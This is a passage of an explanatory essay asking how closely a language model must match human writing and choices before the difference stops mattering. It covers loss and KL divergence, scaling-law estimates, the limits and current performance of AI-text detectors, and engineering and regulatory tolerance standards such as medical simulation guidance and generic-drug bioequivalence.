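# How closely must a language model imitate human thinking before the difference stops mattering?

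## What does it mean for a text predictor to approximate human thinking?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do software agents that write code or handle paperwork. Language models get most of their abilities from text that people wrote, including web pages, books and forum arguments. Because they are fitted to human writing, they approximate the writers, at least in what those writers would write next. How good the approximation has to be is a practical question whenever a model replaces a person, for example as a survey respondent or a programmer.

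### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In an invented example, a model given the unfinished sentence "She boiled the kettle and made a cup of" assigns a probability of 0.70 to "tea", 0.20 to "coffee" and 0.05 to "cocoa", and divides the remaining 0.05 among all the other tokens in its vocabulary. To write, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sentence and runs the model again on the longer text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, defines a language model solely by its ability to predict the next token. A model can also answer questions this way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" the likely next token is "Charles", and after that "Darwin".

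Developers train the network by running it over existing text and scoring each prediction against the token that the human writer chose. The score is the cross-entropy loss, which Jurafsky and Martin reduce to the negative logarithm of one probability:

loss = −log q(actual next token)

Here q is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the writer went on with "tea", the loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The loss is 1.61 for "coffee" and 6.9 for a token to which the model gave one chance in a thousand. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the average loss slightly. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Throughout training, the network receives the true human text up to each point, but when it generates text, it has to continue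 from its own output.

The loss would not reach zero even for a perfect model, because people do not all write the same thing. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied this around 1950 by having people guess a hidden passage letter by letter. In one of his examples the player gets THE without help, has to be told the first three letters of ROOM, and then supplies the M. No skill at English would have told the player that the sentence was about a room. This leftover uncertainty is the entropy of the text. Whatever the model loses on top of it is the model's own error, and the name for that is KL divergence:

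KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log( p(w) / q(w) )

The sum runs over every token w, and p(w) is the probability that people write w at that point. If 60 per cent of people would finish the kettle sentence with "tea" and 30 per cent with "coffee", and the model gives every other token the correct probability, then the term for "tea" is −0.09, the term for "coffee" is 0.12, and every other term is zero. The KL divergence is therefore about 0.03 nats, and the model's average loss at that point exceeds the entropy by the same amount. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of KL divergence as the expected extra length of a message when someone encodes human text with a code designed for the model's text.

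The entropy of the human text doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the expected loss is the same task as minimising the KL divergence, as *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) sets out. In this precise sense, this kind of training pushes a model towards the people who wrote the text. But nobody knows p, the probability distribution of the human source. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that training has access only to samples from that source, never to its probabilities. A developer who sees the expected loss drop by 0.1 nats knows that the KL divergence dropped by the same amount, but can't tell from the loss alone how much divergence is left.

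### Base models and assistants

All of this describes a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Few people use one directly. An explainer from the University of New Mexico compares the base and "instruct" versions of Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, on the same input. The base version continues the user's text as if it were any other document, since nothing has marked it as one side of a conversation.

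Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into stages. In instruction tuning, the model is still trained to predict tokens, but on a collection of requests and good responses. In preference alignment, a person or another model chooses between two responses to the same request, and training makes the chosen response more likely. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correctly solving problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, logic and code.

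Only the first of these stages is imitation in the old sense. A rater may prefer an answer that hardly any human would have written, and a checker for a mathematics problem doesn't test whether a person would have solved it that way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that the result is still best understood as a human-like character, or persona, which the network learned from text and post-training refined. Even on that view, an assistant represents one unusual character rather than writers in general.

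*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's next-token predictions, which is how spread out the probabilities are. On ordinary web text without chat formatting, the median entropy was 1.74 nats, about as uncertain as a fair choice among five or six tokens. On the model's own chat responses, the median was 0.02 nats, which can mean that a single token has 99.7 per cent of the probability. Some of that gap is expected, because a model can predict its own output more easily than a web page written by someone else. But within conversations, entropy was also clearly lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's, so the role matters too. A claim that language models match or fail to match people therefore needs to specify the kind of model and its role.

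### Text, choices and process

A claim that a language model approximates human thinking needs to specify what the model is supposed to match. A base model is trained to match only the text that people write, and even that match has detectable flaws. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) had open models from two families regenerate text from three domains of human writing, then compared the complexity of the sentences with that of the originals. On several measures, the models' text was less varied, its average had shifted, and it had fewer of the rare sentences at the far end of the human range. Someone reading a single paragraph would probably not notice these differences, but they would matter to a linguist using the paragraphs as a sample of how people write.

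A model can also be built to match people's judgements and choices, such as which option a person picks, how she rates a policy or whether she accepts an offer. The prose around the answer hardly matters here. The standard in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) is that the model should produce accurate data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. Centaur was built directly for this purpose. Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times that the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz and his colleagues trained a Llama model on more than 10 million responses from over 60,000 volunteers in 160 psychology experiments, rewarding it whenever it responded as the human had. When shown some of a volunteer's responses that had not been in its training data, Centaur predicted the remaining ones well.

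A language model's ability to write good text is weak evidence that it can predict people's choices. It can write a convincing letter from a voter who opposes a new tax and still badly misjudge how many voters oppose it, because the letter only has to be plausible for one person and doesn't depend on how common that person's view is.

Third, a model might approximate the process by which people reach their judgements. There is a respectable argument that text prediction leads to this by itself. Marks and colleagues give the example of a document that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it accurately, a model needs some grasp of multiplication. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them wants and believes. The argument seems right, but it doesn't establish that the model thinks as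 a person does. One person multiplies 347 by 20 and by 8 and adds the results. Another multiplies 347 by 30 and subtracts 694. A pocket calculator uses neither method, and all three get 9,716. If the document contains only the answer, any procedure that produces it will do equally well in training. Written-out working narrows the range of procedures that fit, but people leave much of their thinking unwritten.

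Researchers disagree about whether the process should matter at all. In *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, Flórez Sánchez (2025) distinguishes reliabilists, who accept an opaque model if its results have been dependable so far, from opponents who want to look inside before they trust it, because a flawed procedure can produce correct results. The philosophers Ladyman and Nefdt lean towards the reliabilist position on language. In *LLMs Models*, they hold that a language model can be a good scientific model of certain aspects of human language even if it does not reveal the mechanisms that produce them in people. Stafford, in *Predicting human behaviour*, worries instead that a model that captures the observed data without the principles that generated them has nothing to carry over to new situations.

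Stafford's point is strongest under distribution shift, when the situations a model meets in use differ from those it was fitted to, but it looks too strong as a general verdict. A network that has learned a working method of multiplication may be able to apply it to numbers it never saw, even if the method isn't the one schools teach. How much carries over has to be determined for each task. Imitating human text is easier than imitating human choices, imitating the way people reach those choices is harder still, and success at one level does not establish success at the next.

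### The mathematician and the engineer

Imagine a mathematician and an engineer looking at the same model. The mathematician objects that an approximation is never the thing itself. The number 3.14 is not π, and neither is 3.14159 or any other decimal that stops. Calling the difference small does not make it zero. In the case of a language model, the KL divergence is zero only if the model's probabilities equal the human ones for every token, in every context that people actually produce. This is more than pedantry, because a small average error can hide a large error of some particular kind. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* derives a bound on how far a property of the model's own output can drift from the same property of human text, and in the worst case even a small cross-entropy gives little control over it. (How quickly anyone would notice such a mismatch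 is a separate matter.)

An engineer judges an approximation by whether its error is small enough for the intended use. Suppose a pipe has to be cut and bent into a hoop one metre across. The correct length is π metres. Using 3.14 for π makes the pipe 1.6 millimetres too short, which doesn't matter if the joint can take up three millimetres. Using 3 makes it 14 centimetres too short, and the pipe is scrap. For a hoop a hundred metres across, even 3.14 leaves a gap of 16 centimetres, so whether 3.14 is accurate enough depends on the hoop.

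Engineers apply this attitude to far messier things than pipes. Mill (2023), in *apenwarr on insight, engineering, and how an LLM might relate to them*, quotes the blogger apenwarr as saying that nobody builds a paperclip that can bend a thousand times, because it would cost more and nobody needs it. Some paperclips will snap at the first bend anyway, and the engineer's job is to know what fraction will and design around it. People also fail at a known rate, and according to a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced, process engineers routinely allow for production-line operators' errors and build in ways of catching them.

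Two terms make the engineer's question exact. The context of use is the specific decision or task for which someone relies on an approximation. The tolerance is the largest error that would not make the outcome worse in a way anyone cares about. There are established methods for setting a tolerance, which has to be set for each use rather than for the model. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in which GPT-4 forecast the results of experiments. It was often good at ranking the treatments by their likely effect, but its estimates of the effects were about twice the real size. That error is harmless for a charity that only wants to know which of two letters to send. But a researcher who used the doubled estimate to plan a study would recruit only about a quarter of the people she needs, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to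 the square of the effect size.

Passing in one context of use doesn't show that a model will pass in another. Luke Hewitt, interviewed by Stanford University (2025) about simulating human subjects, suggests asking whether the new use is close enough to those for which the model has already been validated. He thinks that in most cases we can't yet be confident that it is.

People answer inconsistently, which also complicates measuring how closely a model matches them. The human noise floor is how much people disagree with each other, or with their own earlier answers, on the same question. If respondents repeat their March answers in April only 80 per cent of the time, a model that matches the March answers 80 per cent of the time does as well as the respondents themselves, so it would be odd to expect 95 per cent from the model.

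The noise floor is sometimes a suitable tolerance, but an error no larger than it can still matter. People's inconsistencies tend to scatter in both directions, so they largely cancel in an average over a thousand respondents. GPT-4 tended to overestimate, and averaging does not remove errors that lean one way. Some jobs also require greater accuracy than the noise floor allows. Pharmacists, for example, check each other's arithmetic because the ordinary rate of human slips is too high for patients' safety.

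## Can the match ever be exact, and how quickly does a mismatch show?

Training on a finite amount of text can't guarantee the exact match that the mathematician asks for, for several reasons, and even a KL divergence of zero would leave one shortcoming. But training can shrink the gap, and the size of the gap determines how much text it takes to tell the model from a human.

### Sources of error

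Finite data is the most obvious source of error. Most passages longer than a dozen words occur only once in the training text, so a typical context has only one recorded continuation, and the network has to estimate the probabilities of the others from similar contexts. A single sentence ending in "tea" could come from a source that writes "tea" there 60 per cent of the time or from one that writes it 90 per cent.

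A model also has a limited number of weights, each stored to a limited number of digits, so any given design allows only finitely many models. Because a source's probabilities can vary continuously, some sources have no exact match among these models. One example is a coin that lands heads with probability 1/π.

A larger model matches the coin more closely, but greater size may not be enough to match human writing exactly. The human source may fall outside the model class, which is everything that a given design can express. A novelist finishing a trilogy draws on the first two volumes and thirty years of memories, while a model reads a limited stretch of preceding text. The standard final step of a language model also gives every token a probability above zero, so the model can't exactly match a source in which some continuation never occurs. Human writing also changes over time, as people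 in 2026 write about things that nobody wrote about in 2020.

Text leaves out most of what its writer thought. A man waiting for the result of a biopsy answers a colleague's message with "Fine, thanks". A model with zero KL divergence would produce "Fine, thanks" exactly as often as people in his position do. Any failure to match his fear wouldn't show up in the loss, because the loss compares only tokens.

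If two sources differ by a small fixed amount per token, a suitable test could tell them apart with near certainty given a long enough text. In this sense, sources that are nearly the same over a single token can be almost completely different over a book.

### The size of the gap

How large is the difference per token? One well-known way to estimate it comes from a formula for predicting a model's loss. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this scaling law to the final losses:

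L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are fitted constants. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is for limited training. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were infinite. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". If it does, the other two terms add up to the KL divergence.

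They then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With their constants taken to four decimal places, the penalty for size is 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.3392, or 0.085 nats per token. The penalty for limited training is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.2849, or 0.142 nats per token. Chinchilla's excess over E is the sum of the two, 0.227 nats per token.

Those constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours of the dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed. Rounding the exponents for publication had made matters worse. The refit changes the excess considerably:

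| Constants | E | Penalty for size | Penalty for limited training | Excess over E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 |

An excess of 0.157 nats means the model typically gives the next token about 85 per cent of the probability an ideal predictor would. At 0.247 nats the figure is 78 per cent.

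The two fits differ by 0.12 nats in E alone, which is most of the gap that the refit leaves. E is a constant fitted by extrapolating the loss curve to infinite model size and data, not a direct measurement of the entropy of human writing. Its value depends on the text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the same formula to models trained on different datasets and got 1.857 for Wikipedia and 1.367 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories. E also includes any error that no amount of size or data removes. If the model class doesn't contain the human source, E is higher than the entropy, and the true KL divergence is larger than the model's excess loss over E.

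Shannon's guessing experiments, which put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, provide a rough check on E. At about four characters per token, an E of 1.7 to 1.8 nats per token is a little over 0.6 bits per character, so the two estimates agree in order of magnitude. But Shannon's range is far too wide to settle a dispute over 0.1 nats per token. Better models won't settle it either, because a model's loss only gives an upper bound on the entropy.

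### How many tokens expose a model

A tester who knew both sets of probabilities could best tell the two sources apart with a likelihood-ratio test. The tester divides each token's human probability by its model probability and multiplies the ratios together. A high product suggests that a person wrote the text. In the kettle example, "coffee" multiplies the product by 1.5 (0.30 divided by 0.20) and "tea" multiplies it by 0.86 (0.60 divided by 0.70). One word is weak evidence, but on human text the logarithm of the product rises on average by the KL divergence with each token.

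A standard theorem, Stein's lemma, gives the speed. If the tester accepts some fixed rate of false alarms on human text, the share of model text that passes for human falls roughly as

error ≈ exp(−n × KL)

where n is the number of tokens. For an error of 5 per cent, n is about 3 divided by the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.25 nats per token therefore needs about 12 tokens. Taking the excess over E as the divergence, Chinchilla would need 12 tokens under the printed constants, 13 under the unrounded ones and 19 under the refit. That is roughly one sentence. For the kettle example, at 0.03 nats, the tester would need about a hundred such endings.

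The formula somewhat underestimates how many tokens are needed for such short texts, because Stein's lemma applies in the limit of long texts, and chance still has a large effect over a dozen tokens. If the logarithm of the product follows a normal distribution, keeping both kinds of error down to 5 per cent takes about 22 tokens at 0.25 nats and 35 at 0.157. The calculation also assumes a base model that draws each token from its own probabilities. Post-training moves an assistant further from writers in general, which should make it easier to detect.

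Scaling up a model reduces its excess slowly. According to the refit, a model with the weights and training text of Llama 3.1 405B would have an excess of about 0.08 nats, which by the simple formula would show in 40 tokens instead of 19. To go undetected for 1,000 tokens, a model would need an excess of 0.003 nats. That would take about 90,000 times as many weights as Chinchilla and 50,000 times as much training text, almost certainly more text than people have ever written.

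That last extrapolation is too uncertain to take literally. The scaling law describes one kind of network, trained in one way in 2022. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the law to training runs that used less computation and used it to predict the loss of runs that used more. The predictions got worse as the difference in computation grew. Better training methods can also change the law's constants. But the formula still illustrates the mathematician's point, because no finite increase in scale brings the mismatch to zero, and the detection lengths remain useful as order-of-magnitude estimates.

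### A limit on every detector

A different calculation seems to lead to the opposite conclusion, that detection must eventually fail. It uses the total variation distance, or TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of texts. TV is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same text. Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), proved a limit that applies to every detector, however clever. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of detection methods, gives it as:

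AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random machine text than to a random human one, so guessing yields 0.5. The highest AUROC a detector can reach falls as model text gets closer to human text. At a TV of 0.2, no detector can score above 0.68, and a score of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55.

The two results are compatible because TV depends on the length of the text. For a single token with a KL divergence of 0.25 nats, a standard inequality limits TV to at most 0.35, which puts the ceiling on AUROC at 0.79. That ceiling rises with more text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) showed that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as a detector gets more samples from the same source. The ceiling therefore limits detection of a short message, such as a one-line product review, but has little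 effect on detection of an essay unless the model's divergence per token is tiny.

### What detectors achieve

Nobody can run the ideal test, because it requires knowing the human probabilities. Developers instead train detectors on texts of known origin or ask a strong language model who wrote a text. Neither method has to match the ideal test to be useful, and by late 2026 both work very well on complete documents.

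*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of detecting AI writing on 36,427 documents from 24 benchmarks. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a prompt and the document, each caught 97 per cent of the texts that AI had written entirely. Of 9,687 human documents, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

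These results are recent. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o from 2024 classified the prose correctly 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.2 from 2025 reached 75 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, reached 94. All the models judged the same documents, so the trend shows that detection has improved but doesn't show whether newer models' writing is easier to detect. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) addresses that question more directly, using fresh text from recent models because the older benchmark texts might have been too easy. Both Pangram and its competitor GPTZero caught every generated text. Neither misclassified any of 200 human texts, although that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 1.5 per cent.

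The documents in the larger comparison averaged 751 words, far more than the ideal test would need, so the results don't confirm the figure of 12 to 19 tokens. The results also depend on each document being clearly human or clearly machine-written. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the text, Fable 5.2 classified the prose correctly only 81 per cent of the time. Some of those edits were very light, and it isn't obvious that a human essay should count as machine prose when a model changed 2 per cent of the words.

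### Detectable and harmful differences

For most uses of a language model, detectability is a poor guide to whether the difference matters. An exception is when someone needs to know whether a person wrote something, as a teacher marking an essay does, because then the difference matters only if it can be detected.

Suppose half of all writers spell a colour "grey" and half "gray", and a model writes "grey" 95 per cent of the time. The KL divergence at that word is 0.83 nats, large enough to identify the model after about four occurrences, but the difference does readers no harm. Now suppose a model matches people perfectly except at one token in every 100,000, where anyone competent would write "micrograms" and the model is equally likely to write "milligrams". That error could kill a patient, but the divergence averaged over the text is only 0.000007 nats per token, and the ideal test would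 need more than 400,000 tokens, about the length of several novels, to detect it.

Individual people can also be identified from their writing. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. It named the reviewer of 55 per cent of them without a list of candidates. It also identified the username behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users. The method works mainly for people whose writing was probably well represented in the training data, and it failed completely on stories by unknown authors. Still, many human writers differ measurably from writers in general, and we still consider their writing human.

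The evidence that a text came from one particular person, rather than from the human population as a whole, has a ceiling because that person is part of the population. With eight billion equally likely writers, a text can be at most eight billion times as probable under one person's habits as under the whole population's. In logarithms, that is about 23 nats, however long the text is. The evidence against a model that lies outside the human population has no such ceiling and can keep growing with every page.

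I think this reply is right about identity, because a person's idiosyncrasies and a model's errors are different kinds of departure from the human source. But it doesn't show that the model's departures do any damage. For example, a million harmless spelling choices can identify an author beyond doubt, and the text can still serve its purpose.

### The last fractions of the loss

A more serious worry for the engineer than detection is that a small average gap may consist of the errors that matter most, as in the milligram example. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, made the best-known argument for this in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

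A model that guesses at random among 256 possible characters needs 8 bits for each. During training, learning how common each letter is brings that down to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. These gains are large and come early because every line of text contains letters and words. Later gains are much smaller. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model with no grasp of gendered pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to the total. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun immediately, but it hardly affects the average.

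Mistakes that are harder to avoid add even less to a model's loss. A character who is alive on one page and dead on the next, or an essay whose argument leads nowhere, may add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, though avoiding such mistakes takes memory and reasoning. Branwen took human performance to be about 0.7 bits per character, estimated that models were then more than 0.4 bits worse, and argued that this gap contained nearly everything people mean by intelligence. Branwen compared this to human lives, in which most people handle ordinary actions equally well but a single bad decision among millions can put someone in prison.

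*Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) supports part of this picture. It attributes scaling laws to the structure of natural data, in which there are always more features to learn and each is rarer than the last. But some of the remaining loss comes from rare facts, such as obscure surnames, that a model can memorise without reasoning. Branwen also raised the doubts that a model might use its capacity on ever more literal detail and never learn to reason, that the world might have too little text, and that the network's design might be wrong. Branwen thought GPT-3 had largely answered these doubts. Even so, a model could match the human average loss by knowing far more trivia than any person while reasoning worse, so equal loss wouldn't prove equal understanding.

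Models whose losses differ only slightly can differ greatly in ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's base models and proposed that developers use perplexity, the exponential of the loss, as a shared measure of progress. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability of the correct next token rose only from 37 per cent in GPT-3.5, which wrote passable school essays, to 47 per cent in the model that did original mathematics.

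Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that. They explain that the test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the loss measures prediction of computer code, not of human writing in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens along the way, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models.

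A larger problem for Branwen's argument is that ability can also rise while the loss stays the same. In Anthropic's figures, as reported on a Japanese news page, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 12 points lower. The main reason is post-training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss describes the base model and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

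Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, ability scores still rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall. This estimate may not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

The last fractions of loss can therefore contain hard reasoning, as Branwen argued, but you can't tell from the loss how much of it a particular model has mastered. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to averaging, which merges the losses on individual tokens into "a single, obscured signal". A hospital that wants to know whether a model confuses micrograms with milligrams has to test it on prescriptions, because ordinary text contains too few of them for the average to show the error.

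## How does an engineer decide that an approximation is good enough?

An engineer first establishes what the model will be used for, then how accurate it must be for that use. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to turn doctors' dictated notes into prescriptions. The hospital first defines the context of use, for example adult wards, notes in English, and a pharmacist who checks every prescription. It then lists the quantities that matter there, which include the rate of wrong units but not how much the wording sounds like a doctor's. It sets a tolerance for each quantity based on how serious an error would be. Finally, it measures the model's errors on real notes and checks that they stay within tolerance in all the conditions in which the model will be used, including mumbled recordings and rarely used drugs.

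An engineer can set a tolerance by comparing the model's savings with the harm its errors would do. Suppose the model saves £2 of a doctor's time per prescription, and a wrong unit that reaches a patient does £100,000 of harm on average. If the pharmacist misses one wrong unit in 20, each wrong unit prescribed does £5,000 of harm on average. The savings then cover the harm only if the model adds fewer than one wrong unit per 2,500 prescriptions, beyond those doctors already write. Without the pharmacist, the limit would be one in 50,000. These are the loosest limits anyone could defend, since patients suffer the harm for savings that go to the hospital.

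### Model influence and decision consequence

Makers of medical devices follow a similar procedure when they use computer simulations as evidence that a device is safe. Their standard is V&V 40 (verification and validation), from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. After stating the context of use, the maker rates the risk of relying on the model. The risk depends on how much the model counts in the decision compared with other evidence (model influence) and how much harm a wrong decision could do (decision consequence). The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence has to be that the model is accurate.

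For example, a company might simulate the stresses in a hip implant. If it uses the simulation to shortlist designs for destructive testing, the model's influence is low, because the tests would reveal a weak design. If the simulation replaces the tests, the same error could put a weak implant into a patient. The hospital's pharmacist provides the same kind of check, so the tolerance is twenty times smaller without one.

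The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its guidance on this standard. As Lenz (2022) reported in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, the agency complained in its draft that companies often gave no clear reason to trust a model in its context of use. The final version covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes standalone machine learning, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. The procedure still makes sense for a language model, but the evidence is harder to get. The equations of elasticity give an engineer a reason to trust a simulation at loads between two that she has tested. No comparable theory relates a language model's behavior on one prompt to its behavior on another, so the tests have to cover the conditions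 of use much more densely.

### The 80 to 125 per cent rule

For generic drugs, the regulator sets the tolerance. The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) gives the current rules for an ANDA, which is an application to sell a generic drug. In the usual study, healthy volunteers take the generic and the brand-name drug on separate occasions, in random order, and give a series of blood samples each time. The company uses the samples to measure total exposure to the drug over time and its peak concentration in the blood. For each measure, it divides the generic's average by the brand's and calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio. The generic passes if both intervals lie entirely between 80.00 and 125.00 per cent. The upper limit is 125 because 1/0.80 is 1.25, so the result is the same whichever drug's average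 is divided by the other's.

The rule doesn't allow a company to sell pills that are 20 per cent too weak. If the ratio is 95 per cent and its interval runs from 89 to 101, the generic passes. If the ratio is the same but the interval runs from 78 to 116, the generic fails because the study was too small or too noisy to rule out a large difference. A generic whose true ratio was exactly 80 per cent would pass at most one time in 20.

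This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims equivalence. An ordinary significance test puts it on whoever claims a difference, and a small, careless study will usually fail to find one. A report that a model's answers were "not significantly different" from those of 30 people is therefore weak evidence that they were the same. It would be better to state the largest difference that the data don't rule out.

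The FDA also specifies the range of conditions under which companies must test a generic. Food can change how quickly a pill releases its drug, so many generics require one study in fasting volunteers and another after a fatty breakfast of 900 to 1,000 kilocalories. Companies must submit their failed studies as well as the successful ones, and they can't drop a volunteer's results merely for being extreme.

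The tolerance also depends on the drug. Some drugs reach quite different blood levels in the same person from one dose to the next, even when every dose is the brand-name product. If that variation is 30 per cent or more, the FDA lets companies use wider limits, scaled to the variation. It tightens the limits for drugs such as warfarin, where a small change in the blood level can do serious harm.

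### Equivalence for a set of tests

The same idea has a general mathematical form. Let P be the human source and Q the model. A test f is any rule that turns a piece of text into a number, such as 1 if the writer orders tea and 0 otherwise. F is the set of tests that matter in the context of use. The model is good enough if, for every f in F,

|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ ε_f

Here E is the expected value, or long-run average, and ε_f is the tolerance for that test.

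In the kettle example, the model gives "tea" 70 per cent instead of 60 and "coffee" 20 per cent instead of 30. A café that used the model to decide how much tea to buy would overestimate tea's share by 10 percentage points. If it only needed the total number of cups for tea and coffee, there would be no error, because both sources give the two drinks a combined 90 per cent. F can include a detector's verdict if someone needs to know who wrote the text, and leave out the spelling of "grey" if nobody cares about it.

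Adding tests to F makes the standard stricter. If F contains every possible yes-or-no test, the largest difference is the total variation distance, which also limits how well any detector can perform. If every tolerance is also zero, the model passes only if the KL divergence is zero. The mathematician's test is therefore the strictest version of the engineer's. Someone who says a model isn't good enough should be able to name a test that belongs in F and that the model fails.

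*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) works out what it takes to satisfy a large set of tests. It considers programs that give each patient a probability of surviving for five years. Nobody can check such a probability directly, because each patient either survives or doesn't. A tester instead compares the patients' real outcomes with simulated outcomes drawn at random from the program's probabilities. The program passes if, for every test in the set, the chance that the test returns "yes" differs by no more than ε between the real and simulated outcomes.

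A program can pass every feasible test and still be badly wrong about every individual. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell from their records which are which. A program that gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of survival would pass. Its total variation distance from the truth is 0.5, so the mathematician would reject it, even though no doctor with the same records could do better.

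The result also depends on what the tester has access to. A medical board might see only the outcomes, or also the program's prediction for each patient in the sample. In either case, Dwork and colleagues show that a program with size proportional to s/ε² is enough, where s is the size of the tests and ε is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance quadruples the program's size. If the board can also query the program about any patient it likes, or read the code, the program they construct grows much faster, and they prove under plausible assumptions that some steep growth is unavoidable. They conclude that auditors of risk-scoring software should at least be able to query it, because a file of past predictions allows only weaker tests. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that chooses a language model from a vendor's sample outputs.

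### Comparing a model with human annotators

When people disagree about the right answer, an engineer can use the level of disagreement among them as the standard for a model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test for jobs in which people label or rate texts and images. The model and at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The tester picks one person, say Ana, and checks for each item whether she or the model agrees better with the other people. A tie counts for both. The model beats Ana if its share of items is significantly higher than her share minus an allowance, ε. The tester repeats this for each person, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

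The noise floor, meaning how much people disagree with each other, makes a large difference to whether a model passes. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on a task that asked for the relationship between two words, although it matched the majority's label only 39 per cent of the time, because any two people agreed only 33 per cent of the time. GPT-4o failed on a task that asked which of two chatbot conversations was better, although it matched the majority 68 per cent of the time, because the experts on that task agreed with each other much more often.

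Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with at least one of the prompts. The choice of prompt could decide the result, so a pass applies to a model together with its prompt. In one experiment on rating summaries, GPT-4o mini beat none of the annotators with no examples in its prompt, but an average of 77 per cent of them with four.

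The test also applies only to labelling. Calderon and colleagues prove that on tasks with fixed categories, a model that always gives the majority's label gets the best possible score. Researchers want that from a labeller, but in a survey the same model would report a 60–40 split as unanimous, so passing the test is no evidence that a model can stand in for a population.

### How many people a model is worth

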